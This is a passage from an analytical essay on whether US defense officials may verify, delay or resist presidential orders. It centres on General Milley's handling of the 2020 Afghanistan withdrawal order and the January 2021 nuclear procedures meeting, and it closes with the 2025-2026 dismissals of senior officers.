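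Within two days, Trump had signed an order to bring everyone home. John McEntee, the White House personnel director, had given Douglas Macgregor, a retired Army colonel, some scribbled notes and told him, "This is what the president wants you to do," according to Axios (2021). Macgregor advised making Afghanistan the priority and putting the decision in a presidential directive, but McEntee's office did not know how to write one. Late on November 10, one of McEntee's subordinates called Macgregor and said they had no model to follow, according to Axios reporting quoted by the Cato Institute.

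According to Good Morning America's description of a book by the journalist Jonathan Karl, Macgregor told them to open a cabinet, find an old presidential decision memorandum and copy it. McEntee and an assistant wrote the order, had Trump sign it and sent it to Kash Patel, Miller's new chief of staff. McEntee later confirmed the central facts to the House January 6 committee. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that he recalled typing the order and getting Trump's signature.

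On November 11, Milley received an unclassified, two-line order. He told the House in 2021 that it directed the military to leave Somalia by December 31 and Afghanistan by January 15. In 2024 testimony, he gave the Somalia deadline as December 15, according to the Washington Examiner's *Milley confirms he got piece of paper ordering full withdrawal from Afghanistan*. He told the January 6 committee that the order was "odd", "nonstandard" and "potentially dangerous", and that he thought it neither feasible nor wise, as Air Force Times' *Trump ordered rapid withdrawal from Afghanistan after election loss* (2022) reports.

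The order's content was lawful, but a personnel director had drafted it, nobody had asked the chairman for advice, and it went to an acting secretary who had been in the job for two days. A recipient could reasonably wonder whether Trump had understood the order, or had even signed it.

Milley and Miller went to the White House to ask about the order. *Revealed*, a Disqus Refugees repost of a news story about the 2024 hearing, quotes Milley as saying that they went "to confirm that order because we had not been consulted on that". Milley's emphasis was different in his 2021 House testimony, when he said he had talked to "some folks, not the President" about the order's costs, risks and feasibility.

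Together, the two accounts show that Milley checked whether the order was real and advised against it on the same visit. Both actions were lawful. Keith Kellogg, a retired general who was Vice President Pence's national security adviser, supported him inside the White House and told senior staff that carrying out the order would be "catastrophic".

The White House withdrew the order. On November 17, a new order directed the military to cut its force in Afghanistan to 2,500 troops, plus enabling forces, by the same January deadline. According to the report of Milley's 2024 testimony, the new order came from Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser.

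This is the clearest known case of senior officials verifying an unusual presidential order. Unlike Schlesinger and Esper, Milley and Miller had a signed document, and both Milley and the man who typed it later testified about it. Checking was also easy. The deadline was two months away, so a short delay mattered little, and Milley and Miller could go to the building where Trump worked.

It is unclear who decided to withdraw the order. Milley did not speak to Trump about it and testified only that the order "was rescinded". If Trump changed his mind after hearing the objections, his advisers had done their job. If aides withdrew the order without asking him, they vetoed a presidential decision, though White House staff would be more to blame than Milley. It is more likely that Trump changed his mind. Axios introduced its investigation as an account of why he "blinked", and Miller publicly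 announced the new troop level as Trump's order, so Trump could hardly have missed the change.

The Cato Institute's article treats the episode as part of a larger effort by officials to obstruct Trump's withdrawal. It warns that the Pentagon will "stymie, lie, dissemble, sabotage, and stonewall", and quotes Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon as saying the generals "literally would not give you any information". If that is true of earlier years, officials were slow-walking then, but it describes November poorly, because Milley and Miller took their objections straight to the White House.

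Milley's conduct under Joe Biden also counts against the idea that he would never have carried out a full withdrawal. Milley advised keeping about 2,500 troops in Afghanistan, but Biden decided in April 2021 to remove them all, and the military did so. "We all render our advice, and Presidents make decisions, and then we execute," Milley told the House. Biden's staff had spent more than two months reviewing the question and hearing from the commanders before he decided, while Trump's order had reached the commanders without any consultation.

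The troop numbers leave room for some suspicion. Miller announced on January 15 that 2,500 troops remained in Afghanistan, but Milley testified that there were about 3,500 when Biden took office five days later. The November 17 order allowed enabling forces beyond the 2,500, which may explain the difference. It would still be useful to know whether anyone told Trump about the additional 1,000 troops.

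### Speaker Pelosi's call

On the morning of January 8, 2021, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office asked for an immediate call with Milley about "urgent matters". Pelosi wanted to know whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. According to his memorandum on the call, Milley told her the president has sole authority to launch them "but he doesn't launch them alone". He repeatedly assured her there was no chance of "an illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch".

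Milley's assurance to Pelosi did not clearly cover the launch she feared, one that Trump ordered in a rage. Such a launch would have been neither accidental nor unauthorized, and it might not have been plainly illegal.

*Peril* reports that Milley went much further, agreeing "a hundred percent" when Pelosi said Trump was crazy and guaranteeing that the military would not do anything "illegal or crazy". Milley told the Senate that he had explained to Pelosi he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. Two months later, the January 6 committee read the book's version to him. Mediaite's *‘Extraordinary Moment’* quotes his answer, "That's right," and treats it as an admission that he had agreed with her about Trump. This is possible, but the committee's question was long and ended with his assurance that any launch would have to go through the process. He may have been confirming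 only that part, though he did not deny the rest at that point.

The guarantee about "crazy" orders is the more troubling part of the reported conversation. Promising to refuse crazy orders, rather than illegal ones, amounts to promising a veto, and Milley could not have delivered one because the chairman commands no forces. He may only have been trying to calm a frightened politician, but Pelosi might reasonably have concluded that he would stop Trump.

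### The nuclear meeting of January 8

After speaking to Pelosi, Milley called several officers into his office. The table compares *Peril*'s account of the meeting, as summarized by The Japan Times and by Greenberg and Jacobson, with what Milley told Congress.

| | *Peril* | Milley's memorandum and testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Who attended | Senior military officers | The vice chairman, the watch officer of the National Military Command Center, and senior officers of the Joint Staff |
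| What Milley told them | To "do the process" of consulting him if they received an order to attack | A refresher on procedures that their staffs practiced daily |
| Which orders | Any attack, including a nuclear one | Nuclear launches |
| How the officers responded | Each one agreed aloud, which Milley reportedly considered "an oath" | Not mentioned |
| Why he held it | To forestall a rash order from Trump | To refresh everyone's memory after Pelosi's call |

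In both accounts, Milley held the January 8 meeting about the procedure for launching nuclear weapons, and he accepted that only the president could order a launch. In both, he also expected to take part in the process, through the decision conference that precedes a launch or in some other way. In neither account did he tell anyone to disobey Trump.

Milley's attendance list makes the meeting look more routine, because most of the people he names were his own staff in Washington. He does not list the head of Strategic Command, who would have carried out a launch, although his phrase "among others" could include him. Milley does list the watch officer. According to Milley's memorandum, the chairman operates the command system that connects the president to the nuclear forces, so Milley had an ordinary reason to go over its procedures with the officer on duty. But the watch officer was also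 well placed to call Milley if an order came in, so the conversation could have been both a refresher and a precaution against Trump.

Chappell (2021) reports that two weeks before the hearings, Milley's spokesman had described the meeting as a reminder to uniformed leaders of the procedures "in light of media reporting on the subject". The memorandum instead gives Pelosi's call as the occasion. The difference may not mean much, because the Washington Post reported on her call the same day. It matters more that neither the memorandum nor Milley's opening statement denies that he asked each officer to agree. A commander who goes over a procedure may well look around the room and ask everyone to confirm that they have understood it, and an admiring or alarmed witness could later call that an oath.

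If *Peril* is right, whether the meeting was proper depends on what the officers thought they had promised. The Bloomberg editorial in The Japan Times suggests that Milley may only have urged them to keep him informed of outlandish orders. That would have been acceptable, because such communications normally went through the chairman under the command plan Trump had signed. Having the officers wait for his approval would have been improper, because it would have given him a veto.

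If Trump had bypassed Milley and called Strategic Command himself, as the plan allowed, an officer could still have verified the call. But an officer who delayed a genuine order only because Milley had not been consulted would have been disobeying the president to keep a promise to someone with no power to command him. This is why a personal pledge is worrying. Officers have already sworn to support the Constitution, and they should not need to promise the chairman anything to follow an existing procedure.

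If Milley's account is right, the refresher was proper. He would have overstepped only by adding a requirement to the procedures or by hiding the meeting from his civilian superior. He told Congress that he had immediately informed Miller of Pelosi's call, but neither the memorandum nor his opening statement mentions telling Miller about the meeting. Telling Miller mattered because he, unlike Milley, had command authority. Schlesinger could at least argue that he was protecting his own place in the chain of command. A precaution against irregular orders in January 2021 was Miller's to take, even if he had held the job for only two months.

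The two versions may not be independent. Republicans accused Milley of leaking to authors, and Axios reported that even some of his friends were uncomfortable with the impression that he had talked to several authors on "deep background". If Milley or his aides supplied the scene in *Peril*, his office was the source of both the dramatic version in the book and the cautious one given to Congress. Accounts from the officers who attended would be better evidence.

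On this evidence, Milley probably reminded the officers that he had a part in the process and asked them to confirm that they understood. Pelosi's call and his own fears about Trump make it unlikely that the meeting was only routine. But there is no good evidence that he told anyone to hold an order until he approved it. The arrangement was never tested, since Trump is not known to have considered using nuclear weapons.

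### The charges against Milley and his replies

Trump said that if Milley had offered to warn China of an attack, "that's treason". The charge fails legally even if the story is true, because treason under the Constitution means waging war against the United States or helping its enemies, and the country was not at war with China. Senator Marco Rubio made a more serious accusation when he asked Biden to fire Milley for working to "actively undermine" the commander in chief. Rubio warned that letting a general substitute his own judgment for a president's would set a dangerous precedent.

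Milley's spokesman initially said that all the general's calls to foreign counterparts were "staffed, coordinated and communicated" with the Defense Department and other agencies, according to CFJC Today's *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict*. Milley later told the Senate, "At no time was I attempting to change or influence the process." He also denied trying to usurp authority or insert himself into the chain of command, and said he was only in the chain of communication, which carries orders and advice.

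The distinction is a good answer to part of Rubio's charge, because it explains why Milley might remind officers to involve him. But it gave him no right to hold an order back. The defense therefore works only if Milley asked the officers to tell him about an order without asking them to wait for him before carrying it out.

At the House hearing, Representative Mike Turner argued that if China feared an imminent attack, this was a matter for the president, the cabinet and the leaders of Congress, and Milley should not have handled it himself with a phone call. Turner also claimed that Milley had told nobody in advance, including the secretary of defense. Milley answered that the intelligence had appeared in the President's Daily Brief and gone to the vice president, the CIA director and others, and that Esper had directed him to call Li.

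Turner was wrong about the secretary, at least for the October call. But Milley's answer showed only that the White House had received the intelligence, not that anyone there had chosen the response. Lloyd Austin, Biden's secretary of defense, told Turner that he would follow "standard protocol" and consider the kind of steps Turner had described, but added that the secretary at the time had known about Milley's actions.

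Turner's last complaint was that Milley had talked to reporters while Congress knew nothing. Milley offered to go through the intelligence with him line by line, but this was eleven months after the October call, and the public had already learned about the call from a best-selling book. Biden said he had "great confidence" in Milley and kept him as chairman. The Pentagon penalized Milley only in 2025, after Trump had returned to office.

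## Whether such checks are legitimate

The quarrel over General Milley revived an old disagreement about what officers and officials owe an elected president they believe is dangerous. One camp thinks they may advise and object but must then carry out any lawful order. The other thinks the oath to the Constitution sometimes requires them to go further. Both accept that a service member must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, so they disagree only about lawful or legally doubtful orders, and about presidents who seem unfit to give them. The argument for obedience is stronger in most of those cases, probably except when a president uses the forces to avoid losing office. Under that argument, officials are largely free to check an order and object to it, but can rarely justify holding it back in secret.

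### The argument for obedience

Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, made the classic case for officers' obedience to civilian decisions in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which the war colleges still teach. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer 2025) describes it as a kind of bargain in which officers stay out of politics and accept civilian decisions, and civilians leave them free to master their profession. If officers' political views began to affect decisions, the government would care less about their competence and more about protecting itself from them. In Huntington's view, an officer may warn a statesman that a war will end in catastrophe, but if the statesman goes ahead, the officer must "fall to and make the best of a bad situation".

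Maurer applies Huntington's view to a chairman of the Joint Chiefs whose president wants troops in American cities for reasons she believes are false. The chairman would presume the order lawful, offer workable options, keep her doubts from the press and Congress, and carry out whichever option the president chose. If an order seemed illegal, Huntington thought the officer should give considerable weight to the statesman's view of the law, and that judges exist to settle such questions. Maurer answers that judges can rarely rule before a military operation begins, and that a senior military lawyer may now be telling the commander that the president's plan breaks the law.

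Political scientist Risa Brooks has a different doubt, that officers who learn to keep away from politics may not notice when they are taking part in it. She also argues that silence is political if it makes military leaders look complicit. Milley's walk to St. John's Church in 2020 is a good example. Representative Adam Schiff told him at his January 6 committee interview that his part in the walk had helped politicize the military, and Milley agreed.

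Huntington's argument is about soldiers defying civilians, so it also fits only some of the known episodes. Schlesinger, Mattis and Esper were civilian secretaries with command authority under the president. The complaint against them is that voters elected the president, not the secretary.

Peter Feaver's theory covers that complaint better. He treats the civilian leader as a principal and the officer as an agent, as an economist would treat an employer and an employee. An agent who follows his own preferences, or his organization's, instead of the principal's is "shirking", and the principal controls him by monitoring and punishing him. Feaver wrote about the military, but the logic extends easily to a secretary of defense. In an article that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn argue that civilians have authority because of elections,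 not because they are wiser. Civilians "have a right to be wrong", and a president may even micromanage if he thinks it necessary.

Slow-walking an order is an almost pure case of shirking. On Feaver's theory, secrecy is the worst feature of secret screening because it prevents the president from detecting and punishing it. Esper, by contrast, dissented publicly from the Pentagon podium, and Trump fired him five months later.

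Feaver and Kohn's own reasoning implies a limit to the right to be wrong, however. They call the electorate "the ultimate principal". A president who ordered troops to keep him in office after he had lost an election would be overriding the voters, so he could hardly claim their authority for the order. What Feaver calls the civil-military problem is that a society arms people for its protection and then has reason to fear them. Feaver assumes that the danger comes from the soldiers, but Maurer argues that it can also come from the civilian who commands them. Maurer concludes that neither a right to be wrong nor a duty to defy can be unconditional.

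This exception would cover what Schlesinger said he feared in 1974, that Marines would help Nixon resist removal by Congress, but not a withdrawal from Afghanistan or a strike on Iran, however unwise.

In a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article, Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben accused the military of resisting presidents on ordinary policy. As quoted in Schake (2021), *The Process Is Working*, the article describes an institution that "selectively implements executive guidance" and generals who dictate a president's options or slow down what he has decided. If the article is right, officials who hold up an order in a crisis are doing what they have already done with ordinary policy, and there is less reason to expect them to stop when the crisis ends.

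Schake found this assessment too grim, and Defense One's *US Civil-Military Relations Are Complicated, But Not Broken* (2021) took a similar view. Both sides can cite Afghanistan, since officials resisted Trump's full withdrawal but carried out Biden's. Feaver and Kohn also offer an innocent explanation for some delays. Presidents like to decide late and keep several options open, while officers want one clear decision early. A staff that is slow to produce alternatives can therefore look obstructive without intending to be.

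In *Who Checks the President?*, Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) make the case for obedience. They argue that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the American people, rather than the military, should check contentious policies.

But those other checks have had mixed results. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) recounts that both houses of Congress voted in June 2026 to order US troops out of the war with Iran, the House by 215 to 208 and the Senate by 50 to 48. The resolution did not have the force of law, and the war went on. The Supreme Court was more effective in December 2025, when it refused to let Trump send National Guard troops into Chicago.

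But generals do not gain Congress's powers when Congress is weak. Congress controls the money for every war, and a majority that votes for a nonbinding resolution has not authorized a commander to end the war on its behalf. James Joyner, writing in War on the Rocks, argues that if Congress worries about an erratic president, it should write safeguards into law rather than expect generals to ignore a lawful nuclear order. This is a good answer for policies that unfold over months, but it offers little help with a launch order that takes effect in minutes, at least until Congress passes such a law.

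### Arguments for a wider duty

Defenders of officers like Milley usually argue that an officer who blocks a president's attack on the Constitution is keeping his oath. An article from the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argues instead that an officer keeps his oath by obeying the president, because the Constitution puts the president in command. It adds that Milley's approach would require every officer to be an expert on constitutional law.

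Events in 2020 and 2021 give the Claremont article some support. Maurer counts 22 generals and admirals, 19 of them retired, who publicly criticized Trump's handling of the protests in the first week of June 2020, and nearly all of them referred to the Constitution. In May 2021, 124 retired officers signed a letter that alleged fraud in the 2020 election, questioned President Biden's mental condition and described public health rules as an assault on constitutional rights. These officers also presented themselves as defenders of the Constitution and had sworn the same oath as Trump's critics, though their evidence was far worse. Officers can agree that they owe loyalty to the Constitution and still disagree about who may decide that a president has forfeited their loyalty.

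James Baker, the former military judge, gives the oath a more definite meaning. In Just Security, he describes a constitutional "compact" in which troops obey and the chain of command, civilians included, commits to a meaningful process for keeping orders lawful. On this view, an official who receives an order that skipped the process may insist on it before acting. That strongly supports Milley and Acting Secretary Miller, who in November 2020 questioned an Afghanistan order that a personnel director had typed, but it does not support anyone who blocks an order that went through proper review.

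Baker's compact also depends on civilians keeping their side of it. Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth described the top military lawyers he had fired as potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". With fewer independent lawyers reviewing orders, senior officers have more reason to ask questions themselves. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026) argues that generals and admirals are "not mere conduits of orders" and must ensure that orders are lawful and defensible.

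Andrew Milburn, a retired Marine officer, argues that officers must use moral judgment even when an order is legal, because they have responsibilities to the nation and to their own troops. Cohn, Margulies and Robinson reply in *What Discord Follows* (2019) that Milburn conflates three different reasons for disobeying.

The least controversial reason for disobeying an order is that following it literally would defeat its purpose. Milley, when he was Army chief of staff, gave the example of a young officer ordered to seize Hill 101 and destroy the enemy, who then sees that the enemy is on Hill 102. Another reason is conscience. Cohn and colleagues think most people would accept that at some point an officer's morality must come before a lawful order, and Milburn agrees that an officer who disobeys must accept the consequences. The dangerous reason is disagreement with the policy. Officers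 will differ about which wars serve the national interest, and if they could decide how the country uses its forces, they would soon decide budgets and weapons purchases too.

Milburn is right that a legal order can be monstrous and that few people would admire an officer who carried it out. Conscience justifies openly stepping aside and accepting the consequences, but it is a much weaker defense for an official who stays in his job and quietly changes what the president asked for, as Mattis reportedly did when Trump wanted Syria's president killed.

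Schlesinger's instruction and Milley's January meeting both arose from a fear that the president might be in no condition to give orders. None of these reasons quite fits that fear, because an order from such a president could still be legal and consistent with stated policy. Only the 25th Amendment directly addresses a president's fitness, and it gives generals no part in the decision.

Ghiotto, in *(Un)lawful Orders*, begins with the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity. He argues that if a president need not fear prosecution, the military should be the final check on criminal orders, but its members lack the tools to do this. He develops an example from the dissents. In it, a president who has lost an election invokes the Insurrection Act, declares his opponent the cause of an insurgency, and orders SEAL Team 6, a Navy special operations unit, to kill him. The president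 could cite the Act and a supporting opinion from government lawyers to give the order a "gloss of legality". The officers receiving it would have to apply a vague, legalistic standard and would face serious punishment if they got it wrong. Ghiotto fears that they would obey and become "the vanguard of a presidential coup".

An order to murder a politician is probably so plainly unlawful that many officers would refuse it despite the gloss. Ghiotto's analysis is more worrying for less extreme orders, such as sending soldiers to guard polling places in one party's strongholds. It also counts against informal screening, because officers who cannot reliably recognize an unlawful order will sometimes block a lawful one. Ghiotto proposes formal remedies, including a new executive order, more independent military lawyers and legislation to remove the gloss.

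Nohle's proposal in *Opinio Juris* would widen the legal grounds for refusal by protecting a soldier who honestly and reasonably believed that an order exceeded the legal powers of the person giving it. Courts could then rule on the refusal. In response to the usual objections about discipline and democracy, she argues that military effectiveness is worth having only for purposes the law allows, and that obedience serves democratic control only while commanders respect the limits the public has set in law. She does not expect many refusals, citing psychological research in which ordinary people tended to obey even when they had no legal duty to.

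That may underestimate the trouble. American lawyers have argued for decades over which wars need Congress's approval, so many soldiers could honestly and reasonably believe that a given war was illegal. Courts would have to decide a question they have usually avoided, possibly during the fighting. Still, soldiers would refuse openly, and a judge would review their refusals. The right would also have given commanders firmer grounds to refuse the order people feared in 1974 and 2021, a nuclear first strike that Congress had not authorized.

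### An exception for emergencies

The most careful defense of Milley, Dehn's *The Good Officer?* (2022), claims no general right to resist. It starts with an 1810 letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that saving the country was a higher duty than obeying its written laws, but that only people with great responsibilities could rely on this, and only at their own risk.

Dehn turns the idea into a test modeled on the criminal-law defense of necessity. The official must reasonably believe, "to a moral certainty", that the president's order or plan would be unlawful or would clearly damage constitutional principles of the highest importance. He may then take only the steps he reasonably thinks necessary to stop it. Dehn later added, in a version Maurer quotes, that the steps must do less constitutional harm than the order and must be likely to stop it at least long enough for others to intervene.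 The test could therefore justify delaying an order, but it would almost never justify a coup.

Dehn thinks that reasonable measures to stop a president from overturning an election or starting an unnecessary war would pass his test. It is less clear that Milley's nuclear meeting would. If Milley only reminded officers of the procedure, he needed no special defense. If he had them promise to wait for him, he acted on a suspicion about Trump that fell short of moral certainty, with no order or known plan to object to. Dehn would let officials act on anticipated orders and would weigh how likely and how terrible the harm was, so a small precaution against nuclear war might still qualify. Maurer objects that Dehn gives no way to tell which principles are of the highest order, or what to do when two of them conflict. This gap is serious because civilian control of the military is surely one of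 those principles.

Alexander Vindman, the Army officer who exposed Trump's pressure on Ukraine in 2019, argued that Milley should have resigned rather than undermine the nuclear chain of command. Dehn replies that Trump had just put loyalists in important posts, so Milley could reasonably have believed that resigning would make an abuse easier. Tom Nichols, a professor at the Naval War College, wrote that Milley had overstepped his authority and that "we should be glad for it."

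An advantage of Nichols's position over Dehn's is that calling the act a breach and forgiving it does not authorize the next general to do the same. The disadvantage is that an official in a real emergency cannot know beforehand whether anyone will forgive him.

Maurer proposes reducing that uncertainty by statute. Under his "safe harbor", a senior officer who received an apparently unlawful or unconstitutional order would first advise the civilian leader against it. If that failed, the officer would have to report promptly to the leaders of the armed services committees in Congress. An officer who resigned in good faith would keep his retirement benefits. No officer would gain the power to arrest a civilian. Maurer rules this out because two writers had publicly urged Milley in 2020 to have Trump removed by force if he lost the election and would not leave. The safe harbor would give Congress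 a chance to act against a troop deployment, but a nuclear launch would be over before the committee leaders had read the report.

### Deliberative friction

Shulkitas is concerned with orders that are each lawful but cause damage together. He calls this constitutional corrosion, meaning the use of lawful powers to disable another institution's independent role or to turn loyalty to an office into loyalty to a person or party. He compares it to welding a warship's hull, where each seam looks harmless and the purpose becomes clear only when the ship is finished.

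A single officer usually sees only one part of the problem. Shulkitas proposes deliberative friction, a signed objection that goes to both the commander and an inspector general but does not stop the order. An inspector general or congressional committee that receives several of these objections may recognize a pattern that no individual officer could. Federal law already protects officers who communicate lawfully with Congress and inspectors general. Shulkitas would add a duty to raise such concerns and a procedure for keeping them on file.

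The main strength of this approach is that an officer's mistake does little harm, because the order goes ahead anyway. Shulkitas tests his proposal on a case in which the officer is wrong. But this also means that friction cannot stop an order, which people who want a wider duty will find inadequate. Carrie Lee, whom Shulkitas cites, found that professional duty gives an officer no guidance when the courts may uphold orders that undermine democracy. A signed objection would not have stopped those orders either.

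Presidents may dislike the proposal too. Feaver and Kohn warn that civilians often hear a threat when officers present their "best military advice", because rejected advice can leak and embarrass whoever rejected it. A signed memorandum accusing the president of damaging the Constitution would be far more politically damaging. Congress and the inspectors general would have to keep such records confidential until there was a pattern worth investigating.

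Deliberative friction would have done little about the danger Schlesinger feared in 1974. Nixon had given no order to object to, and Schlesinger's only superior was Nixon. Marines could also have acted on a telephone call to their barracks long before an inspector general opened a letter. But friction could have worked well on Schlesinger's own instruction. If General Brown had sent him a signed note recording the request and any doubts about it, historians would know whether commanders were supposed to wait for Schlesinger's approval. Nixon might also have learned of the instruction from such a note, which was presumably a reason not to write one.

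Much the same is true of January 2021. A memorandum about Trump's state of mind would not have slowed a nuclear launch, but it would have been useful for the officers in Milley's office to write down what they had just agreed to. They could also have sent a copy to Miller.

Friction is better suited to slower decisions. Officers could have used it in June 2020 if Trump had ordered troops into Washington, or in November 2020 against the order to leave Afghanistan. Milley and Miller's response to the Afghanistan order came close to friction, since they took their objections to the White House and left the decision to it.

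### Six acts compared

The acts differ on five questions: whether the official was in the chain of command, whether he was verifying an order or vetoing it, what legal basis he had, whom he told, and whether the president could overrule him. The answers below are based on the most likely version of each episode and note where the evidence is uncertain.

| Act | In the chain of command? | Verification or veto? | Legal ground | Who knew? | Could the president overrule it? |
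|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger's instruction, 1974 | Yes | Verification if he meant only to check an order; veto if he meant to approve it | Good for calls from aides, weak for a direct order from Nixon | Brown and probably the other Chiefs; apparently not Nixon | In law yes, but only if he found out |
| Mattis's delay over Assad, 2017 | Yes | Veto, if Woodward's account is right and Trump meant it as an order | A good reason to object, but none for pretending to agree | An aide; possibly Trump | Yes, if he realized what Mattis had done |
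| Esper's dissent, June 2020 | Yes | Neither; it was advice and public disagreement | His duty to advise; Trump had given no order | Trump, then everyone | Yes, by invoking the Insurrection Act or firing him |
| Milley's calls to General Li, 2020 and 2021 | No | Neither; there was no order to check | Esper's instruction in October; an approved policy on contacts with China in January | Defense and other officials; apparently not Trump in October | Only if he knew |
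| Check on the Afghanistan order, November 2020 | Miller yes, Milley no | Verification, together with advice | The order was irregular, and Trump had not consulted his chairman | White House staff and probably Trump | Yes, by repeating the order |
| Milley's nuclear meeting, January 2021 | No | Verification if it was a reminder; veto if the officers promised to wait | Good for a reminder, none for holding an order | The officers there; no sign that he told Miller or Trump | He could bypass Milley, but would not have known about any promise |

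Being in the chain of command did not make an official's act proper. Mattis was in the chain, and his reported conduct is the hardest of the six to defend, while Milley acted quite properly when he helped to check the Afghanistan order, although he was outside it. Being in the chain matters mainly when somebody wants an order held, which a secretary, unlike a chairman, can require.

The officials also relied little on illegality as a reason for their actions. Only Mattis had an obvious legal objection, and he reportedly kept it to himself. By contrast, when Trump suggested striking Iranian cultural sites, military leaders and the defense secretary said publicly that such strikes would be illegal and that the forces would follow the law of war, according to HeraldNet's *Milley's calls reflect crisis; just not military one*. Trump and the public could then judge the objection for themselves.

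The most important of the five questions is whether the president knew. Trump knew that Esper opposed using the Insurrection Act, and the White House knew that Milley and Miller had doubts about leaving Afghanistan by January. Trump could have insisted in both cases, so the decision was still his. Nixon could not have overruled Schlesinger's instruction, because he apparently never learned of it. Milley's October call also falls short on this question.

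Defenders of screening can reply, with good reason, that a check the president can overrule will not stop a president who is determined to do something terrible. Esper could only make it politically harder for Trump to send in the troops, and Milley and Miller could only get the White House to reconsider its order. To stop Trump altogether, officials would have had to act without his consent and probably without his knowledge. Checks of that kind are the most likely to work in the worst case, but they are the hardest to justify in all other cases, because nobody can correct the officials if they are mistaken about the president.

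Open checks at least provide time and witnesses. A president who has to repeat an order, or replace the official who questioned it, acts in front of more people, and some of them can go to Congress. That is substantial protection against a bad troop deployment but poor protection against a nuclear launch, which is a good argument for putting any delay in launching into law, as Betts and Waxman proposed.

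### The danger of precedent

An official who screens orders usually has one president in mind, but the method works against any president. Suppose that in the summer of 2021 a different chairman had believed the 124 retired officers who questioned Biden's mental condition. He could have called in the watch officers, reminded them of his role and asked them to check with him before acting on any order to speed up the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Many people who praised Milley would have called this insubordination, even though the chairman, like Milley, would have been acting on doubts about the president's mind, fear of a disaster and an oath to the Constitution.

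The two cases differ in their evidence. Milley acted two days after a mob had attacked the Capitol to keep Trump in power, while the retired officers' letter repeated false claims about an election. This difference matters a great deal in judging Milley afterwards, but it is less of a safeguard beforehand, because the official who wants to hold an order also decides whether the evidence is good enough. Esper's "Four No's" covered lawful decisions as well as misuse of the military, which shows how easily the range of decisions that officials screen can widen.

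Officers can also use the need to verify an order as an excuse to disobey it. In the summer of 1932, President Herbert Hoover had General Douglas MacArthur, the Army chief of staff, clear protesting veterans from part of Washington. Maurer recounts that the White House sent word to stop before crossing the Anacostia River to the veterans' main camp. MacArthur said he could not be "bothered by people coming down and pretending to bring orders", crossed the river and destroyed the camp. He later wrote that the message had left the decision to him and that the protesters had set the fires. But he never tried to check with Hoover or the secretary of war whether the order was genuine. He thought the country was close to a Communist uprising, and he told reporters that within another week the government might have been in peril.

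Milley and Miller also doubted an order, but they went to the White House and asked about it. An official who claims to be verifying an order should be able to show that he promptly asked somebody who could answer and then acted on the answer, and MacArthur could show neither.

Secret precedents also tend to grow, because nobody can check their limits. Milley reportedly took the 1974 instruction as his model, though unlike Schlesinger he had no command authority. Dehn, who hopes that officials will rarely need to do the same, repeats *Peril*'s broader version of the instruction, in which commanders were to check Nixon's direct orders with both Schlesinger and the chairman.

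Jefferson addressed the danger of precedent by arguing that an officer who broke the law to save the country must "throw himself on the justice of his country". Neither Schlesinger nor Milley faced such a clear judgment. Ford kept Schlesinger for more than a year, and Biden kept Milley until his term ended in 2023. Congress questioned Milley at length but did not change the law on the chairman's role, so the next chairman will have no clearer idea of what he may do.

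## Removal and discipline of those who question orders, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, a month after returning to office, Trump fired Milley's successor as chairman, General Charles Q. Brown, without explanation. Brown had served less than a year and a half. Since then Trump and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth have dismissed or pushed out more than two dozen senior officers, replaced the services' top lawyers and opened an inquiry into Milley. Hegseth also tried to demote a retired Navy captain, now a senator, who had told troops they could refuse illegal orders.

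Schlesinger, Esper and Milley could screen orders only because of the jobs they held, and a president can give those jobs to people who won't screen them. Public evidence links only a few of the recent removals to doubts about a particular order. But the administration has openly said it wants officers who share its outlook, and those still serving know that others were removed.

### The measures against Milley

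On January 28, 2025, within days of taking office, Hegseth withdrew the security detail that Milley had kept in retirement and suspended his clearance. CBS News reported that Hegseth also told the Defense Department's inspector general to examine Milley's conduct, so that he could decide whether to reopen the question of Milley's retired rank. Hegseth's chief of staff, Joe Kasper, gave the reason in a statement quoted in Axios' *Gen. Milley to lose security detail, clearance and face probe, Pentagon says* (2025): "Undermining the chain of command is corrosive to our national security."

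According to The Washington Times (2025), the controversy was mainly about Milley's calls to Chinese officers, which Trump officials thought exceeded his authority. Milley can answer this charge more easily than most, since Esper had ordered the October call. The January 2021 meeting about nuclear weapons would be a more useful subject for an investigator.

On his last day in office, President Biden had pardoned Milley, so the main penalties still available were administrative, such as a lower retired rank. *Senators demand new investigation into former Gen. Milley's conduct* (Shane, 2025) reports that Republican senators pressed for a further investigation and for punishment in May 2025. Milley lost his protection and his clearance at once, but he is not known to have lost a star. The inspector general is not known to have published any findings that might justify or discredit the penalties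 he did receive.

### Dismissals and blocked promotions

When the administration relieved Admiral Linda Fagan, the head of the Coast Guard, shortly after the inauguration, it cited "leadership deficiencies" and "operational failures", according to Axios' *The other regime change* (2026). More often, it gave no reason for a dismissal. RTÉ lists others who lost their posts in 2025, including the head of the Navy, the leaders of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Air Force's vice chief of staff and three top military lawyers.

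In April 2026, during the war with Iran, Hegseth asked General Randy George, the Army chief of staff, to retire immediately. *Three Generals Ousted as Pentagon Shakeup Hits War Command* (2026) reports that Hegseth removed two other senior officers at the same time. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), told a hearing in May that Hegseth had given no explanation. Reed said George was among more than two dozen generals and admirals fired over the previous year "not for cause, not for misconduct".

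By September, only the Marine Corps and Space Force chiefs remained of the service chiefs Hegseth had inherited, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). The article also cites a New York Times report that Hegseth had personally struck at least 45 officers from promotion lists during the year. Blocking a promotion attracts less attention than firing a service chief, but it affects much more junior officers who might have become combatant commanders or joined the Joint Chiefs in ten years.

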